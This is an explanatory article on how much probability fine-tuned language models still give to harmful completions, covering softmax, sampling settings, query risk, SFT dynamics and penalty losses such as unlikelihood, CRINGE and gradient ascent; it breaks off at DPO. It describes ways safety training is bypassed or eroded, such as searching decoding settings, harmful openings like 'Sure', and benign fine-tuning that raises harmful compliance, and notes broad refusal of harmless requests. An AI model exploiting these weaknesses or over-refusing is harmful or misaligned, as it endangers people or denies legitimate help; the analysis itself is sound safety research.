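# Residual probability of harmful completions after positive-only fine-tuning

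## What is the residual probability of a harmful completion?

The residual harmful probability is the total probability that a trained model still gives to harmful completions of a stated prompt, under stated sampling settings. A language model is a program that takes a prompt, such as a user's question, and produces the text that follows, called a completion, one small piece at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next piece and picks one, usually at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to a refusal on one run and to usable instructions for a crime on another.

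Developers first train a model on a very large body of text, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection meant to shape its answers. Positive-only fine-tuning makes examples chosen as good, such as refusals of dangerous requests, more likely. The standard method is supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on safe answers, which uses no harmful answers in the calculation. A second family of methods also uses bad examples and directly lowers their likelihood through a part of the training update called the negative gradient. It includes the unlikelihood loss, which penalises tokens the model should not produce, and preference losses such as DPO (direct preference optimization), which raise the probability of a chosen answer relative to a rejected one. Most released models have had both kinds of training. Neither kind brings the probability of a harmful completion to exactly zero, because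 the last step of the model's computation gives every possible token a nonzero probability.

### From logits to completions

The pieces of text are tokens: words, parts of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary, which typically has tens of thousands of entries. Given the text so far, the network computes one real number for each token in the vocabulary, its logit. A higher logit means a likelier token. The softmax function then turns the logits $z_1, z_2, \dots$ into probabilities:

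$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j)}$$

The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every numerator is positive and every token gets some probability. Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, counted this as a limitation of softmax and proposed a replacement that can return exact zeros. With softmax itself, a token's probability reaches zero only in a limit, as its logit falls infinitely far below the highest one; *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (2018) makes the same point about the case where one token should take all the probability. (On real hardware an extremely small number can round to zero, but no training method relies on that.)

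Softmax gives every token a nonzero probability, but that probability can be arbitrarily small. The ratio between two tokens' probabilities is the exponential of the difference between their logits, so a token whose logit is 13.8 below the top one is a million times less likely than the top token, and a token with twice that gap is a trillion times less likely. A residual probability of $10^{-4}$ matters a good deal, while one of $10^{-40}$ would never matter, and only measurement can show which a given model has.

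The probability of a whole completion is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt and all the tokens before it. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) describes this left-to-right product as the common assumption behind text generation. Because each token's probability is positive, the product is also positive, so under plain sampling every finite string of tokens, including harmful ones, is a possible completion of every prompt.

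Any particular long text is extremely improbable, whether it is helpful or harmful. For example, 200 tokens with a probability of one half each have a joint probability of about $6 \times 10^{-61}$. The residual probability of a harmful completion is the sum over all harmful completions, and those that share a single early token can make up most of it. Suppose a model opens its answer to a dangerous request with "Sure" 4.7% of the time, and 90% of the answers with that opening turn out to be harmful. Those harmful answers alone add about 4.2 percentage points to the total, however improbable each one is.

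### What the sampling settings change

The probabilities above are computed directly from the logits. Whoever runs the model usually alters them before sampling a token, and this can make some completions impossible. The table shows an example with an invented vocabulary of three tokens, whose logits are 5, 2 and −3.

| First token | Logit | Plain sampling | Temperature 0.5 | Top-p at 0.99 | Greedy |
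|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sorry" | 5 | 95.23% | 99.75% | 95.26% | 100% |
| "Sure" | 2 | 4.741% | 0.247% | 4.743% | 0 |
| "Step" | −3 | 0.032% | 0.00001% | 0 | 0 |

Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so each prompt has only one possible completion, with probability 1. If that completion is a refusal, the residual probability of a harmful completion is zero, regardless of the other tokens' logits.

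Temperature is a positive number $t$ that divides every logit before the softmax. Plain sampling uses $t = 1$. Lower values widen the gaps between logits and push probability towards the top token, so sampling approaches greedy decoding as $t$ approaches zero. Every token still keeps some probability at any temperature above zero. *Sparse Communication via Mixed Distributions* (2021) describes the resulting distribution as more peaked but never sparse.

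Truncation sets the probability of some tokens to exactly zero. Top-k sampling keeps the $k$ most likely tokens and discards the rest. Top-p sampling, introduced by Holtzman and colleagues as nucleus sampling, keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$. Both methods then scale up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to 1. Truncation was meant to improve the quality of the text. Holtzman and colleagues found that plain sampling from GPT-2, a 2019 model, drifted into incoherence, and they blamed the "unreliable tail", tens of thousands of improbable tokens that together receive too much probability. *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* (2022) attributes that tail to softmax, which has to give unrealistic continuations some probability.

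Truncation removes some harmful completions, but it would be a mistake to treat it as a safety measure. It removes only completions that need, at some step, a token outside the kept set. A harmful completion made entirely of kept tokens remains possible, and rescaling can make it slightly more likely, as happens to "Sure" in the top-p 0.99 column. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson et al., 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a nonzero true probability, meaning that it could occur at that point in real language. People do write harmful text, so a harmful continuation can easily meet this condition.

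Raising the sampling temperature can make a harmful completion more or less likely. It raises the probability of a harmful opening that is less likely than the refusal, and lowers the probability of one that is more likely. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) gave 876 harmful requests to four models of 7 to 12 billion parameters, at four temperatures with five random seeds each, and had another model label every answer as a refusal, partial help or compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of requests whose label changed between seeds rose from 5.1% at temperature 0 to 23.6% at temperature 1. Yet across the models, full compliance was lowest at temperature 1, at 3.0%. Larsen suspects that higher temperatures produce less coherent answers that fail to engage with the request, which would be a poor way to make a model safe. Five samples per setting mostly detect requests that the model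 answers inconsistently, many of them about copyrighted text, and provide almost no information about risks of one in ten thousand.

Even at temperature 0, where each request should in theory have only one completion, labels changed for between 4.9% and 12.0% of requests, depending on the model. Larsen attributes this to small rounding differences in graphics processors' arithmetic and to inconsistent labelling.

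### Query risk

To turn the idea into a number one needs a rule for what counts as harmful. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, use a harm judge, a classifier $h$ that reads a prompt $c$ and a completion $x$ and returns 1 for harmful and 0 for anything else. The query risk of the prompt is the probability that a completion drawn from the model gets a 1:

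$$Q(c) = \sum_x p(x \mid c)\, h(x; c)$$

The sum runs over all possible completions, and $p(x \mid c)$ is the product of the token probabilities described earlier, after the sampling settings are applied. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) defines the same quantity for any behaviour of interest and calls it the elicitation probability.

In their main experiments, Angell and colleagues use a small fine-tuned language model as the judge. It scores each answer from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and they count scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. In one example, Llama 3.1 8B was asked for help making a fake passport. An answer that flatly refused scored 0. Another warned that forgery is illegal, then began to list the steps "for educational purposes", and scored 0.75. If the threshold had been 1, the second answer would have counted as safe, and the query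 risk would have been lower for the same model.

Judges also disagree with each other. Larsen compared two of them on the same answers, and they agreed 89.1% of the time. That much disagreement is tolerable when harm is common but a serious problem when it is rare. Suppose a judge catches a share $s$ of the harmful completions and wrongly flags a share $f$ of the harmless ones. If the true risk is $r$, the measured risk is $s r + f(1 - r)$. When $r$ is one in a million and $f$ is one in a thousand, the measured risk is about one in a thousand, nearly all of it false alarms. The reliability of a very low query risk estimate therefore depends on how accurately the judge classifies harmless answers.

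Query risk depends on the combination of model, prompt, sampling settings and judge. The settings need particular care when anyone can download the model's weights, because users then choose the settings themselves. Angell and colleagues cite earlier work by Huang and colleagues, who drew harmful answers out of such models just by searching over decoding settings.

### Rare outputs and rare prompts

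A harmful completion can be rare because the model seldom samples it on a given prompt (the output tail) or because hardly anyone sends the prompt that triggers it (the input tail). Query risk measures the output tail, since the prompt is held fixed while the completion varies.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied the input tail in isolation. They ran small models at temperature 0, so each prompt had exactly one possible next token and all the rarity came from the prompts, which they drew at random from specified distributions. They then estimated how often the model would output a particular target token, choosing targets with probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$.

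In real use the two mix, and the overall rate of harm is the average of $Q(c)$ over the prompts that people send. Very different models can have the same average. One model might always answer harmfully to one prompt in a million and never to any other, while another has a one-in-a-million chance of answering harmfully to every prompt. Repeating an ordinary prompt will never reveal the first model's fault, which can be found only by searching for the right prompt. Searching doesn't help with the second model because every prompt carries the same risk, so its fault shows only after a great many repetitions.

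Angell and colleagues point out that most safety testing searches over prompts and draws only one or a few completions for each. This made sense as a defence against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's safety training, because, as Wu and Hilton explain, an input that is very rare in training can become much more common once an adversary chooses the inputs. But it leaves the output tail nearly unexamined, and a model that refuses a request under greedy decoding can still give harmful answers over thousands of draws. The input and output tails are also not perfectly separate, since rewording a prompt can shift its query risk by orders of magnitude.

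### The arithmetic of scale

Take a query risk of one in a million, $\varepsilon = 10^{-6}$, and a service that handles a million queries a day, $n = 10^6$. The expected number of harmful outputs is $n\varepsilon = 1$ a day. The chance of at least one on a given day is

$$1 - (1 - \varepsilon)^n \approx 1 - e^{-1} \approx 0.63$$

At an average of one harmful completion a day, about 37% of days would have none, another 37% would have exactly one, and the remaining 26% would have two or more. The chance of at least one over a week is 99.9%. Angell and colleagues use the same figures in a footnote, but treat $n\varepsilon = 1$ as the probability of at least one harmful completion in a day. It is correct as the average number per day, but approximates that probability only when $n\varepsilon$ is well below 1.

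The 63% figure assumes that draws are independent and that every query carries the same risk. The average number of harmful completions does not depend on independence. Where risks differ, Jones and colleagues replace the power in the formula with a product over the individual queries. The power formula also applies to one user who sends the same prompt repeatedly. If each attempt has a one in a thousand chance of success, a thousand attempts give a 63% chance of at least one success.

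A service that handles a million queries a day is small by current standards. People were sending ChatGPT more than 2.5 billion messages a day by mid-2025, according to United Nations University's *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* later reported more than one billion active users of the company's models. At 2.5 billion messages a day, an average risk of one in a million would mean 2,500 harmful outputs a day, and the average risk would have to be under $4 \times 10^{-10}$ to keep the expected daily number below one. These figures illustrate the scale and do not estimate actual harm, because most messages ask for nothing dangerous. If one message in ten thousand were a dangerous request, and each of those carried a risk of one in a thousand, the expected number of harmful outputs would be 250 a day.

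Testing covers far fewer queries than deployment, and Jones and colleagues put typical evaluation sets at hundreds to thousands of queries. If the probability of a harmful completion is one in a million, a test that draws a thousand completions has a 0.1% chance of producing at least one harmful example. The tester would need about three million draws to have a 95% chance of seeing one.

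## What does training only on good examples do to bad ones?

Supervised fine-tuning on safe answers lowers the probability of harmful ones only indirectly. Part of the effect comes from normalisation. The probabilities of all completions sum to one, so raising the probability of a refusal lowers the total probability of the other completions. This effect is predictable but slow. The rest comes from generalisation. The model uses the same weights for every prompt and answer, so an update on one training example also changes the probabilities of text outside the training data. These changes are much larger than those from normalisation, and they can make harmful completions more or less likely.

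### The gradient of the SFT loss

For a prompt $x$ and a good answer with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_n$, the SFT loss (an instance of cross-entropy) is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{n} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

It falls as the model gives the tokens of the good answer more probability. If gradient descent could adjust the logits directly, each step would move a logit by the learning rate $\eta$ times the target probability minus the predicted one:

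$$\Delta z_i = \eta\,(\text{target}_i - p_i)$$

The target is 1 for the token in the training example and 0 for every other token. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) gives the gradient as predicted minus target, rather than target minus predicted, because the gradient points in the direction that increases the loss.

In the invented vocabulary used earlier, "Sorry" has a probability of 95.23%, "Sure" 4.741% and "Step" 0.032%. If the training answer opens with "Sorry", one step raises the logit of "Sorry" by $0.0477\eta$ and lowers those of "Sure" by $0.0474\eta$ and "Step" by $0.0003\eta$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The step lowers every alternative's logit in proportion to its current probability, whether that token would lead to bomb instructions or to a politer refusal. If a harmful token has a probability of one in a million, its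 logit falls by one millionth of the learning rate.

*SRFT* (2025) describes the cross-entropy gradient as raising the probability of the target tokens and lowering that of all other tokens in the vocabulary. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, stress that cross-entropy doesn't directly penalize the other tokens. The two descriptions are compatible because the loss contains only the target token's probability, which depends on the other logits through the softmax denominator.

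Leaving bad examples out makes training stable. Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) point out in *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* that the positive-only objective is bounded, since the model can do no better than match the distribution of good answers. The drawback, they say, is that the objective favors staying close to whatever source produced the data.

### A model with two outcomes

Suppose a model can give only two answers to a prompt, a refusal and a harmful answer, and the training data contain only the refusal. Let $h$ be the probability of the harmful answer and $m$ the refusal's logit minus the harmful answer's logit, so that $h = 1/(1 + e^m)$. Target minus predicted probability is $h$ for the refusal and $-h$ for the harmful answer. In the limit of very small steps, known as gradient flow, the gap therefore grows at the rate

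$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2h$$

where $t$ is the number of steps times the learning rate. Converting this into a rate for $h$ takes the derivative of the softmax, $\partial p_i / \partial z_j = p_i(\delta_{ij} - p_j)$, where $\delta_{ij}$ is 1 if $i = j$ and 0 otherwise; *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (2026) gives the derivation. For two outcomes it reduces to $dh/dm = -h(1-h)$, and so

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = -2h^2(1 - h)$$

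The square slows progress because a small $h$ shrinks both the push on the logits and the change in probability that a given push produces. Once $h$ is small, $1/h$ grows by 2 per unit of time, so after long training $h \approx 1/(2t)$. The exact solution from an even start, $m + e^m - 1 = 2t$, gives the following times.

| Harmful probability | Logit gap | Training time $t$ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 2.2 | 5.1 |
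| 1 in 100 | 4.6 | 51 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 6.9 | 502 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9.2 | 5,004 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 13.8 | 500,006 |

Reducing a bad completion's probability from one in 1,000 to one in a million takes about 1,000 times as much training, although the logit gap only doubles. The pattern extends beyond the two-outcome case. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that when a linear classifier can separate its training data perfectly, gradient descent reduces the logistic loss in proportion to $1/t$ after $t$ steps, while the weights grow only as $\log t$.

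Real refusals can open in many ways, and that makes matters worse. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026), in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, solved the same dynamics for a vocabulary of $d$ tokens of which $k$ are equally good. Late in training the excess loss, which is then almost equal to the probability of all the wrong tokens together, is about

$$\frac{k(d-k)}{t\,d}$$

With $k = 1$ and $d = 2$ this is $1/(2t)$ again. With a large vocabulary it is close to $k/t$, so ten acceptable openings leave ten times as much stray probability as one after the same training. Zucchet and colleagues also trained small transformers, the type of network behind current language models, on synthetic text with known next-word probabilities. The models systematically assigned probability to words that could not come next, and their fit to a context was worse when more words could follow it.

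### What the toy model leaves out

The $1/(2t)$ rate applies to plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, an optimiser that divides each gradient by a running average of its recent size, so even a tiny gradient can produce a full-sized step. If Adam's steps in the toy model never shrank, the logit gap would grow steadily and the harmful probability would fall exponentially, so reaching one in a million would take only twice as long as reaching one in 1,000. *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) collects earlier results for linear classifiers, in which normalising the gradient also speeds up convergence to the widest margin.

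Adam adds a small constant to its divisor, by default $10^{-8}$, so its steps shrink once gradients fall well below that constant. Barron and colleagues tested how far the gap can grow in small transformers that learned modular addition. The gap kept growing without weight decay, which steadily pulls the weights towards zero. With weight decay, it levelled off near 18, equivalent to a probability of about $10^{-8}$ for all wrong answers together.

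The same may not happen in safety fine-tuning. Those networks had memorised their whole training set, so all the gradients shrank together. In a mixed dataset, examples the model hasn't yet learned keep the running averages large, and dividing a refusal's tiny gradient by a large average leaves it tiny. The true rate for a given harmful completion probably lies between the two extremes, and nobody can determine it from the loss function.

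Rounding also affects the gradients. In bf16, a 16-bit number format common in training, standard code rounds the gradient on the target logit to zero once the other tokens' total probability drops below about 0.4%. With 32-bit numbers, the threshold is about 6 in 100 million. Training still lowers the other logits, but no longer raises the target's. In the two-outcome model, this would halve the speed, so the residual probability would fall as $1/t$ instead of $1/(2t)$.

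The toy model's largest simplification is that it has one prompt and two free logits, while a real model has billions of shared weights and produces its answers over many steps.

### What a low loss guarantees

If a model matches clean data closely enough, its harmful completions must be rare. This can be proved without analyzing the training dynamics. The KL divergence measures how far the model $q$ is from the data distribution $p$. It is the average of $\log(p/q)$ over completions drawn from the data, measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. Let $K$ be its value per completion for one prompt, and suppose the data contain no harmful completions.

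Now sort all completions into harmful and harmless. Merging outcomes into groups can never increase a KL divergence. The data give the harmless group a probability of 1, and the model gives it $1 - h$, so

$$K \ge \log \frac{1}{1-h}, \qquad \text{and therefore} \qquad h \le 1 - e^{-K}$$

For small $K$, the bound is almost equal to $K$. A divergence of 0.01 nats limits the harmful probability to just under 1%, and limiting it to one in a million requires a divergence of about one millionth of a nat. $K$ alone cannot give a tighter bound, because a model that copies the data exactly with probability $1-h$ and otherwise produces harm reaches this one.

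*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (2015) gives an extreme example of such a mixture, credited to van den Oord and Dambre. An image model that draws 99% of its samples from pure noise and the rest from an excellent model has a log-likelihood at most $\log 100$, or about 4.61 nats, per image below that of the excellent model alone. Even on small images, models can differ by thousands of nats, so the noise barely affects the score.

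In practice, nobody can measure $K$ directly. The average loss on fresh data is $K$ plus the entropy of the data, which is the loss a perfect model would still have because good answers vary. If a model's loss is 150 nats per completion, the entropy might be 150 or 149. Certifying that the probability of a harmful completion is at most one in a million would mean knowing the entropy to a millionth of a nat.

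Comparing two models on the same examples cancels the entropy but leaves very little signal. Suppose one model produces no harm and the other is identical except that it assigns harmful completions a probability of 0.00001. The second model's loss on each clean example is higher by $-\log(1 - 0.00001)$, or about 0.00001 nats. Over 10,000 examples the difference adds up to 0.1 nats, which makes the data only 1.1 times as likely under the clean model. Removing the harm would therefore lower the training loss, summed over those examples, by only 0.1 nats. A difference of 3 nats, or odds of 20 to 1, would take 300,000 examples, or three million if the harmful probability were one in a million. Finding harm by sampling from the model would take no more samples than that.

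Clean data is also a strong assumption. If one in 10,000 training answers is harmful despite filtering, a model that fits the data perfectly will produce harmful completions at the same rate. When "good" means only "better than the alternative", the training data can include harmful answers even without a filtering error. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) analyses SFT on the preferred answer from each pair, where both answers come from the same starting model. It shows that the ideal result only reweights the original distribution, in proportion to each answer's average chance of winning a comparison.

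For example, if 10% of the starting model's answers are harmful and annotators always prefer a harmless answer to a harmful one, a harmful answer enters the training set only when both answers in a pair are harmful. This happens 1% of the time, so perfect training would leave a harmful probability of 1%. If the starting probability were one in 1,000, it would fall to one in a million. But with that starting probability, if annotators chose the harmful answer in 5% of the pairs with one harmful and one harmless answer, the final probability would be about one in 10,000, almost all of it due to their mistakes.

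### When good examples raise bad answers

The analysis so far assumes that training can set a prompt's probabilities independently of the rest of the model. That assumption failed in a pilot experiment that Hong and colleagues ran to motivate a loss that penalises rejected answers. They fine-tuned OPT-350M, a small open model, on only the chosen answers from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of paired answers in which annotators marked one as better. For each batch, they also recorded the log-probability of the rejected answers. The log-probabilities of chosen and rejected answers rose together, and rejected answers sometimes ended up more likely than chosen ones.

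The lack of a penalty on rejected answers, which Hong and colleagues blame, can't fully explain why those answers become more likely. If training on one answer taught the model nothing about the others, normalisation would still lower their probabilities, though slowly. For a rejected answer to become more likely, learning the chosen one must also teach the model something about it. Both are replies in a conversation, often on the same subject and in much the same style, and a model trained mostly on web text has to learn these shared features first.

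The experiment shows, in one small model, that training on good answers can make worse ones more likely. It doesn't prove that the model became more harmful. Rejected answers were the ones annotators liked less, possibly because they were dull or unhelpful rather than harmful, and the experiment measured the likelihood of particular texts instead of sampling answers and judging them.

Ren (2025), in *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, gives a mathematical account of the effect. When the model takes one training step on a prompt and answer, its log-probabilities for another prompt or answer change by approximately

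$$\Delta \log \pi = -\eta\, \mathcal{A}\, \mathcal{K}\, \mathcal{G}$$

Here $\mathcal{G}$ is the predicted-minus-target gap on the training example, which drives the update. $\mathcal{K}$ measures how similar the two cases are to the model, meaning how much the same weight changes affect both. $\mathcal{A}$ accounts for normalisation. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) applies the same formula to the first token of an answer, where it holds without the complications of a long sequence.

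Training has two opposing effects on the probability of an answer similar to the training answer. Similarity raises it along with the training answer's probability, while normalisation lowers it as the training answer takes a larger share. Early in training, the gap $\mathcal{G}$ is large and the effect of similarity can be stronger. As the model becomes confident in the training answer, the gap closes, the effect of similarity weakens, and the similar answer's probability starts to fall.

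Ren tested this on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models of 0.4 to 2.8 billion parameters, using two preference datasets, Anthropic's HH and UltraFeedback. The models were trained on 5,000 examples, and Ren tracked the probability of several types of answer for 500 of the prompts. Rephrasings of the good answer became more probable and then less, while ungrammatical strings, which have little in common with the target, fell steadily from the start. Good answers to other training prompts, paired with the wrong question, kept rising because the model was also learning them as answers to their own prompts.

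Hong and colleagues' curves rise together, which fits the early stage of this account. A harmful answer's probability then depends on what the answer resembles and when training stops. A harmful answer with the helpful tone and numbered steps of the good examples could become more likely, though Ren did not test harmful requests separately.

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) includes a positive-only baseline trained for four passes on about 700 harmful prompts from a single category, each paired with a refusal. The model became more likely to refuse in general, well beyond that category. The paper reports this as a failure because its goal was selective refusal. The broader refusal is mostly useful for lowering residual harm, though the model may also refuse harmless requests.

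Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful examples can make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports fine-tuning seven chat models, which already refused harmful requests, on harmless data. Most runs used LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. Alpaca, a set of general instructions with answers, weakened refusal in all 21 runs, with a median rise in harmful compliance of 22 percentage points. Dolly, a similar set, weakened it in 18 runs, with the same median rise, and Code-Alpaca weakened it in 15 runs, with a median rise of 15 points.

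Datasets built around a single task mostly changed compliance with harmful requests by only a few percentage points. The exception was GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, which raised compliance in OLMo-2-13B by 23 to 35 points. Training all the weights increased compliance more than LoRA did and left models complying with 41% to 84% of harmful requests. Runs that differed only in their random seed varied by a median of 5 points and by as much as 26.

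These shifts are much larger than the slow decline in the toy model. Because of them, training on clean data doesn't guarantee a safer model, and a developer who adds a round of helpful examples after safety training has to measure refusal again.

### After a harmful opening

Every response in a refusal dataset is a refusal from the first token to the last, so the model learns what to write after openings like "Sorry, I can't". No example contains an opening like "Sure, here is how", so the loss doesn't directly train what the model writes after one, and those probabilities change only through generalisation.

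In the earlier example, 90% of the answers that opened with "Sure" were harmful. If refusal training cuts the probability of that opening from 4.7% to one in 10,000 but leaves the 90% unchanged, the probability of a harmful answer that opens with "Sure" falls to 9 in 100,000. Getting it down to one in a million this way would require making the opening rarer than about 1.1 in a million, and each further training example has less effect as the model approaches that level.

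Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* that the later part of a refusal teaches a model little that could carry over to the later part of a harmful answer. They use "autoregressive consistency" to mean a model's tendency to continue in the direction its text has already taken. In the idealised definition, for any small $\epsilon$ there is a position in the answer after which the model, even before safety training, gives each next token a probability above $1 - \epsilon$.

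In SFT, a word's contribution to the update depends on the gap between its target and predicted probabilities. If the untrained model already gives the next word of a refusal a probability of 0.99, the gap is only 0.01, so that word contributes almost nothing. The large gaps are at the start, where the model has yet to choose between refusing and complying. Lyu and colleagues prove that the gradient of the late-position probabilities is at most $C\sqrt{2\epsilon}$, where $C$ limits how strongly the logits respond to the weights, and that over a fixed number of sufficiently small steps these probabilities stay close to those of the original model. This would explain an earlier finding by Qi and colleagues that safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer.

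To check the assumption, Lyu and colleagues took 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, and measured the probability that Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B assigned to each successive token. For both kinds of answer, the probability rose steeply over the first few tokens and then levelled off around 0.5, well short of 1. Lyu and colleagues argue that 0.5 is high for a single exact token when many wordings would do equally well, and they present the result as support for a weaker version of the assumption.

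That seems fair, but the proof depends on later refusal tokens being nearly certain. At a probability of 0.5, the gradient on the target logit is still half its maximum, so late refusal tokens do contribute to training, though much of this may only teach the model to prefer one refusal wording over another. The theorem gives a reason to expect weaker learning at later positions, but does not establish how much weaker it is in a real model.

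*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion but explains it differently. It attributes the imbalance to a training signal that is strong at early positions and weakens along the answer, so later positions keep some of the original model's worrying preferences. Neither explanation is specific to positive-only training. Lyu and colleagues' theorem also covers DPO, which does train on harmful answers beyond their openings. Once a harmful answer is under way, its next tokens are predictable too, so by the same argument their gradients are small.

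## How do losses that penalise bad examples work?

These losses directly lower the probability of tokens or answers labelled as bad. How hard a loss pushes once the bad output is already rare matters most for residual harm. The push from an unlikelihood penalty shrinks with the output's probability, as in SFT. Gradient ascent keeps pushing at full strength, and DPO usually falls between the two.

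### Unlikelihood training

The earliest of these losses had little to do with dangerous requests. He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, trained dialogue models to avoid malicious replies and overused stock phrases. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, wanted to stop models repeating themselves. In text that their baseline model wrote with greedy decoding, 43% of the n-grams (runs of consecutive tokens) were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They blamed the standard training loss and added a penalty to it:

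$$L_{\text{UL}} = -\sum_{c \in C} \log\bigl(1 - p(c)\bigr)$$

Here $C$ is the set of tokens to discourage at one position, and $p(c)$ is the model's probability for token $c$ given the text so far. To reduce repetition, Welleck and colleagues filled $C$ with the tokens already in the context, except the correct next token, so they needed no human labels. The full loss is the usual SFT loss plus $\alpha$ times this penalty.

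For a single bad token with probability $p$, one step on the penalty lowers its logit by $\eta p$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. The other logits rise by $\eta p$ in total, split in proportion to their probabilities. In the invented vocabulary used earlier, penalising "Sure" lowers its logit by $0.0474\eta$, the same amount as SFT on "Sorry" does. With $\alpha = 1$ and both terms acting at the same position, the logit of "Sure" falls by twice as much.

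In the two-outcome model, the unlikelihood loss on the harmful answer is identical to the SFT loss on the refusal. Both equal $-\log(1-h)$, because the refusal's probability is $1 - h$. The harmful probability therefore falls as $1/(2t)$ under either loss. Using both with equal weight halves the training time needed to reach a given harmful probability.

Penalising tokens in existing text misses faults that appear only in the model's own writing. Welleck and colleagues therefore added a sequence-level version, in which the model writes a continuation and the loss penalises tokens in repeated n-grams. Fewer than 1,500 of these updates reduced repetition substantially.

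Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the penalty to every token of a reply labelled as a contradiction, using about 110,000 such examples. They measured the effect as perplexity, the inverse of the geometric mean probability per token. Before the penalty, contradictions had a perplexity of 12.5, lower than the 36.7 of neutral replies, perhaps because they reuse many words from the sentence they contradict. Afterwards, the perplexity of contradictions was 248.9, while that of ordinary dialogue had risen only from 11.4 to 11.9. For a ten-token contradiction, the rise from 12.5 to 248.9 makes the whole reply about ten trillion times less likely. In full conversations, the perplexity of contradictions rose only from 35.9 to 63.5, which makes a ten-token reply about 300 times less likely.

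### The CRINGE loss

By 2022 the targets included unsafe dialogue. Adolphs, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *The Cringe Loss*, started from the problem that a labelled bad answer shows what to avoid at each position but not what to write instead. Their loss takes the substitute from the model itself. At each position it samples an alternative from the model's $k$ most likely tokens, leaving out the bad one, and compares the two logits:

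$$L_{\text{CRINGE}} = \log\bigl(1 + \exp(s^- - s^+)\bigr)$$

Each CRINGE step lowers the bad token's logit and raises the alternative's by $\eta\, p^-/(p^- + p^+)$, where $p^-$ and $p^+$ are the probabilities of the bad token and the alternative. If the bad token and 99 alternatives each have a probability of 1%, this equals $0.5\eta$, fifty times the unlikelihood push. But when the bad token is far rarer than the alternative, the push is roughly proportional to the bad token's probability, as it is with unlikelihood. With only two outcomes, both losses give the same $1/(2t)$ decay.

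Adolphs and colleagues acknowledge that the method assumes the model's other likely tokens are acceptable. If the alternative is a synonym of the bad token, the loss raises the synonym's probability.

They also repeated the training on new data. After the first round, the model answered the training prompts again, a classifier labelled the answers, and they added these to the training set. On toxic prompts, the share of replies judged safe rose from 94.5% after one round to 99.9%. The same classifier labelled the training data and judged the test, so the result is not fully independent, although a separate check with Google's Perspective toxicity classifier also favoured the method. The method can only penalise answers that the model produces, so an answer with a probability of one in a million would almost never be labelled.

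### Gradient ascent

SFT minimises $-\log p(y \mid x)$ on a good answer $y$ to a prompt $x$. Gradient ascent reverses the sign and minimises

$$L_{\text{GA}} = \log p(y \mid x)$$

on a bad one. It needs only bad answers. *Large Language Model Unlearning* presents this as an advantage over reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has to make good answers overtake harmful ones over many rounds. According to *Large Language Model Unlearning* (2023), moving directly away from harmful tokens is arguably the most efficient way to stop a model producing them.

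For one token, a step lowers the bad logit by $\eta(1-p)$. A token with a probability of one in a million therefore gets almost the full push, about a million times what SFT or unlikelihood would give it. In the two-outcome model the gap $m$ between the refusal's logit and the harmful answer's grows at the rate

$$\frac{dm}{dt} = 2(1-h)$$

This approaches 2 as $h$ shrinks, so the gap grows steadily and $h$ falls in proportion to $e^{-2t}$.

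The loss has no minimum. As $p$ approaches zero, $\log p$ goes to minus infinity, and each step keeps moving the weights even after the bad answer has become too unlikely to matter. *Large Language Model Unlearning* argues that large models have enough capacity to tolerate this. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found otherwise when training Llama-2-7B-chat to forget some of 200 fictitious authors. When 1% of the authors were to be forgotten, gradient ascent gave its best result at the sixth step and then deteriorated sharply. With larger shares, the model's general ability collapsed too.

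### DPO

DPO needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen ($y_w$) and one rejected ($y_l$), plus a frozen copy of the starting model, called the reference. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, began with the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which is to maximise a reward $r$ minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence from the reference. The best possible model for that goal has the form

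$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\bigl(r(x,y)/\beta\bigr)$$

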